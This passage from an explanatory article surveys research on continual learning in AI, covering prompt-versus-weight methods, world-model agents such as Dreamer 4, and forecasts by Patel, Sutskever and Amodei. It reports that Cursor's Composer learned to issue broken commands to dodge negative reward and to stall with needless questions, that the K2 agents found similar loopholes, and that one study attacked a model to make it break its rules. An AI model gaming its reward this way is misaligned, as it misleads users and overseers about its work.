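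*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) directly compares learning through context with learning through weight changes. An 8-billion-weight model had to obey a set of complicated rules while a second model tried to talk it into breaking them, adapting its attacks as it went. Without any learning, the first model resisted 27.2 per cent of the time. The researchers let it learn from 100 scenarios, seeing each only once, and then tested it on all of them.

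With examples from earlier scenarios in its context, the model held out 24.1 per cent of the time, slightly less often than with no learning. Three kinds of reinforcement learning, applied to a small set of extra weights, raised the figure to between 43.9 and 75.2 per cent. The best, a form of self-distillation that used written feedback, also led to about half as much forgetting between groups of scenarios as in-context learning (4.2 points against 8.9).

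Replay was essential here too, though mainly to get more from each experience. The system stored every conversation and trained on it repeatedly. With one of the algorithms, results improved as the researchers raised the maximum age of stored conversations to 25 updates. Beyond that, training became unstable because the model had changed too much since producing the older conversations. The experiment covered only one task and one small model, but a hundred scenarios is very little data for reinforcement learning, so Patel may be overestimating how much data a weight update needs.

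### Eight methods on the same model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), a broader comparison from the University of California, Berkeley, defines continual learning as becoming more competent as the world changes. That includes handling new kinds of task and keeping up when the answers to an old task change. The researchers tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

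| Method | What it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The instructions given to the model | A model reviews failures, rewrites the instructions and keeps the versions that score best |
| ACE | A file of notes | A model adds, keeps or drops items in a playbook |
| SFT | All the weights | Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers |
| SDFT | All the weights | Fine-tuning that also pulls the model towards its own previous version |
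| GRPO | All the weights | Reinforcement learning that compares attempts within a group, as in K2-Horizon |
| SDPO | All the weights | Training to favour the model's better attempts over its worse ones |
| Cartridges | A small add-on, with the weights frozen | Compresses study material into a block the size of 2,048 tokens of context |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, temporarily | Adjusts them while the model reads an input, then resets them |

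Fallah and colleagues use the name SDPO for self-distillation from written feedback. The Berkeley paper cites the same source for SDPO but describes it as training on pairs of attempts, so the SDPO results in the two papers are not comparable.

In the first experiment the model learned three unrelated tasks in order, with 500 training examples for each: using software tools, answering questions about company finances (FinQA) and answering biology questions. The researchers tested it on all three throughout. If R(i, j) is the score on task j after stage i, the measure of forgetting for three tasks is

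((R(3, 1) − R(1, 1)) + (R(3, 2) − R(2, 2))) / 2

Backward transfer is the average change in a model's scores on earlier tasks, from just after it learned each one to the end of training. Suppose a model scores 60 on tools just after learning them and 55 at the end, and its finance score falls from 65 to 40. Its backward transfer is (−5 − 25) / 2 = −15. Forward transfer measures whether earlier stages helped with later ones. It is the model's score on a task just before it trains on that task, minus the original model's score.

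GEPA learned fastest, raising the finance score by almost 40 per cent, but it lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE showed a similar but less severe pattern. Cartridges and In-place TTT learned little. SDFT and SDPO ended above the original model on finance and biology while keeping the tool score at about 55 to 60 per cent. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above the original on all three scores.

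Some of GEPA's forgetting may come from the rules of the test. Each task required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so instructions tuned for biology could spoil an otherwise correct finance answer. The method also had to carry a single set of instructions from task to task. A real system could save the finance instructions and reload them when needed, which would prevent the loss completely if it could recognise finance questions. A developer could do much the same with weights by saving a separate low-rank set for each task, but each set takes up far more storage than a page of instructions.

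The second experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. In each of three stages, the methods that retrain the weights received 500 changed facts as questions and answers, while Cartridges and In-place TTT received the articles. The researchers then tested the model on 50 changed facts and on 50 that had stayed the same. They gave each answer an F1 score, which combines the proportion of its words that are correct with the proportion of the required words it includes, and counted 0.5 or higher as right. If the right answer is "Buenos Aires", the answer "Buenos Aires Argentina" scores 0.8, because two of its three words are correct and it includes both required words.

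GEPA again scored highest on the changed facts, with 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. It had chosen its instructions by their score on a validation set of changed facts, so its result is hard to compare with the others. SDFT, the most reliable method in the first experiment, fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on unchanged facts, a kind of failure the paper calls "catastrophic memorizing". GRPO gained 1.6 points on average without harming performance on unchanged facts.

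Most of that damage disappears in a cleaner version of the test, described in the paper's appendix. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat an entry or reorder a list, so the researchers removed these, rewrote the questions and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. Models trained with SDFT or ordinary fine-tuning now kept the unchanged facts but did not learn the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the original model in SDPO's case. Reinforcement learning still did better, but its advantage is small and comes from a single run on 50 questions. Even with the best methods, the models learned only a small part of what they were taught.

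In the third experiment, the model read American companies' annual reports, year by year from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Guessing is right about half the time. GRPO did worse than the original model because a share can rise after a bad report, and the method then rewards the wrong reasoning. GEPA, which had done best in the Wikipedia experiment, added general advice about financial analysis that did not help with later years. Near the end, SDFT reached about 62 per cent on future years, but only one such year was left by then, with 50 test reports. That is about 31 correct predictions, which could easily be luck.

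Finally, the researchers tested models on chains of actions in web applications, such as creating a label in Gmail, renaming it and applying it to an email. ACE's notes, written after earlier attempts, raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model's success from zero to 40 per cent, but that model learned from examples recorded by a stronger model, not from its own experience.

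In this experiment, a larger context window did not make a model better at using what was in it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite can accept a million tokens and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 128,000, but Gemini's success rate in Gmail fell from 47 per cent on single steps to 7 per cent on chains of three, while DeepSeek's fell from 70 to 30 per cent. Both models are well behind the best available now, and they differ in much more than window size.

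The Berkeley researchers say their results are not a ranking, because they tested only one small model, which might have behaved differently with reasoning turned on. Their finding that no method did well everywhere is more likely to hold up. SDFT, for example, preserves what the model knows by keeping it close to its previous version, which doesn't help when some of that knowledge has become false.

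### Dividing the work between prompts and weights

A system could learn quickly through changes to its instructions and more lastingly through changes to its weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method called Fast-Slow Training, which alternates between the two.

1. GEPA tries the current instructions on the next batch of problems. A language model reads the attempts and the error messages, and suggests improvements. GEPA keeps four or eight versions that are good at different problems.
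2. For the next six updates, the main model attempts each problem several times, with its attempts divided equally among those versions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights.
3. The cycle repeats with the updated model.

Turing noticed that a reward conveys very little information. Written feedback helps with this problem because an error message can show where an attempt failed, while a score shows only that it failed. In an artificial puzzle about finding a path between two points, reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250 updates, while Fast-Slow Training began to succeed after about 50.

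Tiwari and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning alone on three harder tasks.

| Task | Updates needed to match reinforcement learning's best score | Estimated ceiling, reinforcement learning alone | Estimated ceiling, Fast-Slow Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what a program will output (CodeIO) | 3.0 times fewer | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics (Polaris) | 1.4 times fewer | 46.4% | 49.2% |
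| Checking claims against several documents (HoVer-hard) | 3.0 times fewer | 17.3% | 25.0% |

The ceilings are estimates from curves extended beyond the end of training. Fewer updates also do not reduce computing proportionally, because GEPA has to run the model as well.

At equal scores, the trained model's weights had changed less, and its predictions were up to 70 per cent closer to the original model's by a standard measure called KL divergence. This matters because Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that models forget more when their predictions shift further.

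The method also preserved plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. When a model trained on HoVer-hard after ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, its score fell to about zero within 40 updates and stayed there. A model that had learned mathematics by Fast-Slow Training did nearly as well as one with no earlier training. When the first subject was physics, the difference was much smaller, at 24.2 per cent against 19.9 per cent after 400 updates, so the collapse does not happen with every pair of tasks. In a longer run that moved to a new task every 200 updates, reinforcement learning raised the CodeIO score from 18.5 to 21.1 per cent, while Fast-Slow Training raised it from 18.5 to 39.8 per cent.

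Tiwari and colleagues then measured the effects of the new instructions and the new weights separately. On HoVer-hard, the model scored 11.6 per cent with only the new weights, 10.6 per cent with only the new instructions and 21.2 per cent with both. In mathematics, almost all of the gain came from the new weights, which raised the score from 20.0 to 47.2 per cent. Whether context can replace changes to the weights therefore depends on what the model has to learn. However, all these tasks came with plenty of problems that a developer could score, and a firm with a new filing rule doesn't have such a set.

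### What companies have put into use

Some companies already update their models' weights in response to use. The clearest examples come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, all of which are used to train the model towards the same objective.

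In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. The system turns users' reactions into rewards, trains the model on them and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor argues that this is better than training with simulated users, because the person directing the work is much harder to simulate than a computer.

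According to a summary of the company's results on the developer news site daily.dev, the process used billions of tokens from real sessions. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. These are small gains for so much data, though the company can repeat the process several times a day.

Composer also learned to sometimes issue broken commands, which let it avoid a negative reward, and to put off making edits by asking unnecessary questions. The K2 Team's agents found similar loopholes during training, but Composer found these while customers were already using it.

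Composer learns continually in the sense that its weights keep changing after release, but it learns what its users have in common. Patel had not seen any model learn different things for different users this way, because one user provides too little data. A firm can pay for a separate round of training on its own examples, as Google's customers do. Adding a line to a notes file is a far cheaper way to give the model a single fact, such as that the firm's financial year begins in April.

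## Can a machine learn from experience it seeks out itself?

Cursor's Composer learns from real work, but its users choose the work. Developers choose the texts and problems used to train a model before release. A child also gets plenty of instruction, but she chooses much of what she learns from and how she learns from it.

### What children choose

Dupoux and colleagues think seeking out experience is a large part of what separates children from current AI, drawing on decades of research with infants. Newborns already turn towards faces and voices. The preference for faces needs very little built-in knowledge, because it amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. Infants also pay most attention to sequences of intermediate complexity, so they learn from material of roughly the right difficulty without anyone planning it for them.

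Babies learn some things by watching and listening. Between 6 and 12 months, they get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at distinguishing foreign ones. They learn other things by acting. When learning to walk, they roll, crawl and wobble until something works, rather than starting by copying the way adults walk. Older children who notice they do not understand something may ask for help.

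In a training pipeline, people decide in advance when a model learns by observing and when it learns by acting. A language model mostly learns from existing data first, in pretraining, and from the results of its own actions later, in reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning goes badly, the model cannot switch back to observing for a while.

A chatbot can ask questions, of course, but knowing when to ask is a separate skill, as Composer's unnecessary questions showed.

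### Watching, acting and switching between them

Dupoux and colleagues propose a machine that makes such choices itself. One part, System A, learns by observation. It hides part of its data and learns to predict the hidden part, such as the next token in a text or the next frame of a video. System A can learn a great deal from a large dataset, but somebody has to supply it. It also has trouble distinguishing causes from correlations. A system that only watched people come home in the evening could learn that darkness and lit lamps go together without learning that the switch turns on the lamp.

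System B learns by action. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81. System B can find solutions that nobody has shown it and test causes by pressing the switch, but it needs a clearly defined reward and usually a great many attempts. Dupoux and colleagues estimate that a robot or an animated figure can move in about 200 to 300 independent ways. Even if each of 200 joints could only bend or straighten, there would be about 10⁶⁰ possible movements at every moment.

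Each system can help the other. System A can predict what an action will do, so System B needs fewer attempts. System B can turn the head or pick something up, which gives System A better data.

System A can also supply a reward for curiosity, but the effect depends heavily on how the designer measures curiosity. Suppose a baby has a rattle, a radio that plays only static and a set of stacking cups. She already predicts the rattle almost perfectly. Her prediction error for the static stays at 0.9 however long she listens, while her error for the cups falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in a few minutes. A reward for prediction error would keep her at the radio forever, whereas a reward for learning progress, measured by the fall in her error, would lead her to the cups.

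Imitation needs both systems. A child who watches her father open a jar sees his hands from the outside and has to find out which of her own movements would have the same effect. Robot developers often avoid this problem by having a person steer the robot's arms directly. This produces usable data but limits how many skills they can add and how fast the robot can move.

The remaining part, System M (for "meta-control"), controls which of the other two is learning and from what. It receives a few simple signals, such as a large prediction error, low energy or the sight of someone looking straight at the learner, and connects or disconnects the other parts in response. It does not process images or movements itself.

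1. A visitor squeezes the toy. The squeak is unexpected, so System M directs the child's attention to the toy and lets System A learn from what she sees.
2. After a few squeezes, watching brings no further improvement. System M switches to System B, and the child presses the toy herself.
3. Nothing happens, and her uncertainty stays high. System M directs her attention back to the visitor, who shows her where to press.
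4. While she naps, System M cuts off her senses and muscles. It feeds her memories of the morning to the other two systems, which go on learning from them.

In the proposal, System M never changes during a lifetime. This seems odd, because people learn how to study at school. Dupoux and colleagues answer that a fixed System M can still direct attention to a teacher, and that Systems A and B can then learn from what the teacher conveys.

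### Where the starting state comes from

Each system in the design depends on another already working. System A needs the data that good actions produce, System B needs a useful description of the world before it can act well, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues' solution, borrowed from evolution, is to put one learning process inside another.

1. A set of numbers, which plays the part of a genome, specifies the starting state of Systems A and B and the fixed rules of System M.
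2. A machine built from these numbers lives a simulated life, during which Systems A and B learn under System M's control.
3. A fitness function gives the whole life a score.
4. A search procedure changes the numbers to raise the score, and another life begins.

Chelsea Finn's meta-learning method does something similar on a small scale. The larger version would take an enormous amount of computation, because an entire life supplies only one score. Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to need millions of lives. If each life lasted two years and the simulator ran a thousand times faster than real time, a million lives would occupy 2,000 simulators for a year. The researchers suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied.

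People would make fewer and more general choices under this scheme, but they would still write the fitness function and build the environments.

Dupoux and colleagues call the design a blueprint. They report no experiments with it, and they think broad, fully autonomous learning is "probably decades away". Their evidence is that animals do something similar and that some of the pieces already work separately. In prioritised experience replay, for instance, a reinforcement learning program most often replays the memories whose outcomes it predicted worst. They also warn that a machine with more freedom to explore would be harder to keep to its intended goals.

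### One imagined trajectory

The best-developed piece combines a System A that predicts with a System B that acts. A world model predicts what will happen next, including the results of actions, so an agent can practise in the predicted world. Suppose an agent playing Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks, has to collect wood.

1. Training starts from a recorded moment of play, with the player in front of a tree. The agent estimates the reward it can expect from here at 0.6.
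2. Its policy, the part that picks actions, chooses to hold down the mouse button.
3. The world model predicts what the screen will show a twentieth of a second later. The policy picks its next action from the predicted picture, and so on.
4. At the 60th step, three seconds later, the predicted picture shows a piece of wood, and another part of the network predicts a reward of 1.
5. With a discount factor of 0.997 per step, that reward is worth 0.997⁵⁹, or about 0.84, at the start.
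6. Since 0.84 is more than the agent expected, training makes the actions it took more likely.

In another trajectory, also imagined without running the game, the agent wanders away from the tree. It gets no reward in 60 steps, and its estimate of later reward is only 0.3. Discounted over those steps, this is worth 0.997⁶⁰ × 0.3, or about 0.25, so training makes those actions less likely.

However, mistakes in the predictions accumulate. If each step had an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, a 15-step trajectory would be entirely right 86 per cent of the time, and a 60-step trajectory 55 per cent of the time. An agent that practises in a faulty model can also learn tricks that work only in that model.

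### Diamonds from recorded play

The discount factor and frame rate in this example come from Dreamer 4, an agent that Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) of Google DeepMind describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They wanted it to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions because it requires a series of increasingly good tools.

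Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid players and never interacted with the game during training. It first trained a world model to predict the video, then learned to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards, and finally practised in situations the world model generated. During this practice, the researchers froze the world model and penalised the policy for moving too far from the behaviour it had imitated.

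They tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of games and an iron one in 29 per cent, and it found a diamond in 0.7 per cent, or about seven games. No earlier agent trained on recordings alone had obtained diamonds. An agent that only imitated the recordings, starting from Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games. Imagined practice helped more with the harder items.

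Seven diamonds in a thousand hours is still poor by an experienced player's standards. The researchers had also divided the job into smaller tasks and used a fixed sequence of prompts to direct the agent from one to the next. The paid players had produced all of Dreamer 4's experience, so it sought out none itself. The experiment therefore supports imagined practice but provides little evidence about exploration.

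The researchers also tested the world model directly by asking a person to play inside its predictions. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best rival model. But Dreamer 4's predictions are based on only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

The model needed surprisingly few recorded actions to learn what actions do. Hafner and colleagues gave it all the video but recorded actions for only the first 100 hours. Its predictions of what actions would do were between 85 and 100 per cent as good as with the full record, depending on the measure. In another experiment, it had recorded actions for the game's ordinary landscape but only video of two more unusual regions, where its predictions were 76 to 80 per cent as good. This is encouraging for System A, because video of people doing things is far more plentiful than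 records of their exact movements.

An earlier version of Dreamer did gather its own experience. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), it started from scratch without human recordings, and every copy the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps. At 20 steps a second, that is about 1,400 hours of play. A computer game can easily provide this much trial and error, but a half-trained robot might hurt someone, which is one reason Hafner and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn without interacting with the real environment.

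### Two hours of Atari

Imagined practice can also reduce how much real practice an agent needs. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) limited their program to 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours of play per game.

The program turns the screen into a compact description, and its world model predicts how this description and the score will change, without generating images. Before each move, the program tries out possible continuations in the model and picks the most promising. It then trains its policy on the results of this search. It also revisits old games with its current model, so it can learn from a move again after it has improved.

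Researchers usually put Atari scores on a scale where random play is 0 and the human score is 100 per cent:

(machine's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The program's median score on this scale was 129 per cent. A few games raised its mean to 243 per cent; in Breakout, for example, it scored nearly 14 times the human level. It beat the human score in 15 games and fell short in 11.

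| Game | Human score | EfficientZero V2 | Share of human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 3,035 | 1,887 | 62% |
| BattleZone | 37,188 | 14,433 | 35% |
| Ms Pacman | 6,952 | 2,251 | 29% |
| Hero | 30,826 | 9,705 | 29% |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 1,136 | 25% |
| Alien | 7,128 | 1,558 | 19% |
| Amidar | 1,720 | 185 | 10% |
| Chopper Command | 7,388 | 1,197 | 6% |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 5% |
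| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0% |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only by reaching the other side. A program that never gets across has no reward to learn from. In Private Eye, a detective must find and return stolen objects, which takes a long chain of correct actions. A person understands both aims almost immediately. These failures look more like problems of exploration than of prediction, and a better world model alone might not fix them. The gaps can be closed, though. A rival program called BBF, with the same amount of practice, beat the human score in Kangaroo and Chopper Command.

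In about two hours of Frostbite, EfficientZero V2 reached a quarter of the human score and BBF reached more than half, while the original DQN had not reached a tenth after 924 hours. In over half of these games, a program that starts with no knowledge can match a person with similar practice. This is strong evidence against the idea that machines always need hundreds of times more practice than people.

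However, Patel points out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the original EfficientZero played dozens of simulated games for each step of the real one. In robot-control tasks, the new version simulates 32 states before each action. At that rate, 100,000 real steps would come with 3.2 million simulated ones. Steven Byrnes would presumably count these as practice, as he does a chess program's games against itself. Either way, simulated steps take only computing time, so an engineer with a real robot still benefits from needing fewer real ones.

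### The case against learning from people

EfficientZero V2 chooses its own moves within a game and scoring system that people chose. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want agents with far more independence. They argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can produce competence in many fields but probably not superhuman ability. A new theorem, for example, is by definition missing from existing human data. They also think developers have nearly used up the data that could still improve a strong model.

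Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that achieved a medal-level result in the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. But it still started from human work, and few other subjects have a program that can check with certainty whether an answer is right.

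Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn from a continuous stream of experience over months or years. For example, a health assistant could track someone's sleep and activity and adjust its advice based on what had worked. They also want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions. Someone who eats a cake can report how it tastes, but an expert who only reads the recipe can only guess whether it is good. A program that learns from the expert's verdicts cannot discover a recipe that he underrates.

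The same argument applies to reasoning. A machine trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, they write, might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in objects. People moved past such explanations by testing their ideas against the world, which a machine that only imitates them could not do.

These agents would still take their goals from people. In one version, the user asks to get fitter, a neural network turns this into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's satisfaction gradually corrects the reward. But rewarding an agent for the real consequences of its actions is not always safe. Cursor rewards Composer for how real users react to its work, which is close to what Silver and Sutton recommend, and Composer found loopholes in that reward too.

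Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, in The Decoder, quotes the company's long-term goal as an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and argues that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own output. This objection is fair for pure imitation, but weaker for a language model trained with a proof checker or software tests, because these evaluate the output from outside the model.

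In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the two founders call synthetic data "a big mistake". They base this on their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge can only be approximate and the agent has to keep updating it as its situation changes. Sutton also says that the ideas behind continual backpropagation can completely cure catastrophic forgetting. His published experiments with that method showed that it preserves plasticity, but loss of plasticity is a different problem from forgetting.

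Sutton described his design in a 2025 conference talk, *The Oak Architecture*. Every part of the agent learns continually, including the world model it uses for planning, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions from its experience. It also learns a separate learning rate for each weight. If a weight receives four upward corrections in a row, it is probably moving too slowly, so its rate should rise. If another weight's corrections alternate between up and down, it is probably responding to noise, so its rate should fall. A single rate for both, as in the taxi example, would always be wrong for one of them.

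Oak Lab has begun to publish research on this part of the design. Its first post, which Constantin (2026) covers in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, compares NetworkIDBD with ordinary gradient descent on noisy data. IDBD, which Sutton introduced in 1992, learns individual learning rates. Such a comparison can test one component, but an agent that acts in the world and chooses its own experience would need much more.

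The lab also says that its agents will learn without storing or replaying data (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). Most other work on human-like learning does store or replay data. Dupoux and colleagues give their machine an episodic memory because animals replay their experiences, and EfficientZero V2 learns quickly by reusing old games.

Silver's own company, Ineffable Intelligence, is building a "superlearner", according to its investors Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. They say it will learn everything from its own experience, without pretraining or imitation, in a world built to teach it. Silver and Sutton may disagree about simulators, because the big world hypothesis implies that an artificial world would be too simple. Without pretraining, the agent would also lack the prior knowledge that made Dubey's human players so quick,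 and would have to learn it all from scratch.

### Do today's models already learn from experience?

Language models already learn by trial and error, so the era of experience has arguably begun. Silver and Sutton themselves count the feedback that coding models get from running their programs as an early sign of the change.

Patel attributes a more ambitious version of this view to the leading AI companies. If they train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, the models may acquire a general ability to make progress, recover from mistakes and learn unfamiliar jobs within a session. Developers would then not need to let a model choose its own training, because the tasks they gave it would be varied enough.

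Patel objects that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that many copies of the model can attempt it at once, cheaply and from an identical starting point. Software suits this because a developer can make a thousand copies of a project with a missing feature and set an agent to work on each. Ordering something from an online shop is just as easy to check, but a thousand agents cannot practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel thinks this partly explains why models had been slower to learn to use ordinary websites than to write code.

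Developers can build imitation shops and email programs for models to practise on. Patel says this currently takes a lot of labour, but he expects rapid progress once models can build accurate copies themselves. Other skills are much harder to practise this way. Nobody can rerun a court case or an election a thousand times from the same starting point, and it may take years to find out whether an early decision in a new business was right, by which time customers and competitors have changed.

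The K2 Team's method judges each attempt against the average for the same problem, so the learner must be able to restart the problem and try it several times. A lawyer who argues a case once has no such average. Dreamer 4 instead estimates in advance how much reward to expect, so it needs only one imagined trajectory from each starting point. But in an unfamiliar situation, that estimate may be badly wrong.

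Practice on repeatable tasks may still help with tasks that can't be repeated, just as a first-time candidate for office can bring useful habits from other work. Patel accepts that nobody knows how far this kind of training will generalise. He sees a discouraging hint in a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that performance may drop when a model trained on short contexts has to handle long ones, but he admits he may be reading too much into it.

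He also mentions a more speculative possibility he calls dreaming. After a week at a firm, a model could build a simulation of the work there, practise in it thousands of times and update its weights. This is the method of Dreamer 4 applied to an office. A simulation of a checkout page could be nearly complete, because the page behaves the same way every time. A simulation of a court case would have to predict how a particular jury will react, and the model would get only one verdict to check it against.

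## Why is human-like learning named as the next stage?

Patel's worry about jobs that nobody can rehearse began with his own podcast. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools around language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help him draft essays. He rated their work five out of ten. It bothered him more that the tools did not improve, while his human editors got better by noticing what he and the audience liked. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) calls the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. He roughly defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that could do 95 per cent of knowledge jobs. He thought that if progress stopped that summer, AI would replace fewer than a quarter of white-collar workers.

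### What Patel and Sutskever think is missing

Patel's emphasis has since shifted. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) stresses how much of any job consists of skills specific to one company. By June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he was writing mainly about how much data models need. He has therefore used at least two of the five meanings, continuing to learn and needing little data. He connects them by arguing that one workplace supplies little data, so a model that needs a lot of it cannot learn much there.

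Patel also applies the argument to robots. A person can learn to steer a robot arm by remote control within hours, so the hardware must already be good enough for useful work. He concludes that a human-like learner would largely solve robotics. The example suggests that poor hardware is not the main obstacle, but it doesn't show whether robots lack a better way of learning or just better prior knowledge, because the operator brings a lifetime of seeing and handling things.

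Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is more concerned with how well knowledge generalises. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". One of his examples is a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

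Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever agree that the second will probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He suspects that developers unintentionally make this worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on.

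Sutskever divides AI's recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, when people tried many ideas, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, when companies enlarged one successful recipe. He expects the next stage to be a return to research, with much bigger computers, because text for pretraining is finite and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He considers generalisation the most fundamental problem.

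Sutskever argues that inherited knowledge cannot fully explain human learning. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, but almost none to prepare them for mathematics or programming. People learn those reliably too, so he infers that they have better machine learning. The argument is suggestive, but a programmer may rely on older abilities that evolution had time to improve, such as planning and following a sequence of events. Sutskever says he has ideas about the missing principle but cannot discuss them freely, so nobody outside SSI can test them.

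He expects success to produce a learner rather than a finished expert. He points out that a human being is not an AGI in the usual sense, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning it when needed. He pictures superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Once released, such a system would go through a period of trial and error at work.

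### Does AI need to learn on the job?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has been less worried about continual learning. According to Transformer, he said in August 2025 that there was some evidence it was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

In a February 2026 conversation with Patel, Amodei questioned whether AI had to learn the way humans do. He placed pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between human evolution and learning on the spot, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. If he is right, there is no reason to expect each phase of training to match a kind of human learning, and a model that learns inefficiently in pretraining may still learn quickly within a session.

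Patel asked when an AI would have the skill of a video editor who had worked with him for six months. Amodei answered that a capable enough system could read the old interviews, the reactions to them and the edit history, could talk to the staff, and could then do the job. He gave a 90 per cent chance that such a system would exist within ten years. He also said that engineers using Anthropic's coding tools seldom complained that the model hadn't spent a year at their company.

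Patel objected that programmers are unusual because their code is already a written record of the work. Amodei replied that, in that case, reading the code had given the model what a new employee takes six months to learn. They therefore disagree mainly about how much of a job's knowledge exists in a form a model can read.

In February 2026 Patel gave models about seven out of ten for choosing clips, compared with five for his tools in general eight months earlier. These are one person's informal scores, but they are slight evidence that a user can get better results on a task when a new model arrives, even if no model learns from him.

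Whether Douglas's prediction comes true depends on what counts as satisfying. Google researchers have since added the missing replay stage to their Nested Learning work, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. Their method, publicised in October 2026, alternates between waking and sleep. While awake, the model holds new information in fast, temporary memory. While asleep, it takes no input and does the following:

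1. It activates small groups of unused weights and trains them to reproduce what the temporary memory holds, so new facts need not overwrite old ones.
2. It clears the temporary memory for reuse.
3. It generates practice material that mixes knowledge from different fields, selects the most useful samples and trains on them. The researchers call this dreaming.

The model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages in turn with almost no loss on the earlier ones. It also absorbed facts from documents better than ordinary fine-tuning did. People still set its design and training rules, although some popular accounts claimed that it makes itself smarter. It is a research result, and Google has not announced a product that uses it.

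*Denser neq Better* (2026) reports less encouraging results for on-policy self-distillation, in which a model with more context teaches a copy of itself. The method made models specialise faster, but it did not prevent forgetting and sometimes failed badly on material unlike the training tasks. Fallah and colleagues had found less forgetting with a method of this kind than with in-context learning, so its benefits seem to depend on the task. In August 2026 Patel still described continual learning as something to come. Douglas's prediction looks premature if it means a model that learns a job as a person does, though Cursor already updates a product based on how people use it.

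Other people have given dates too. The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever’s New Playbook for AGI* reports Sutskever's range of dates, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes a reply to Patel from Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*.

| Forecaster | When stated | What is supposed to happen | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas | By January 2026 | A satisfying solution to continual learning | 2026 |
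| Kokotajlo | 2025 | Flexible learning on the job, with a 50 per cent chance | End of 2028 |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person, with a 50 per cent chance | 2032 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning, after a weaker version in 2026 | 5 to 10 years later |
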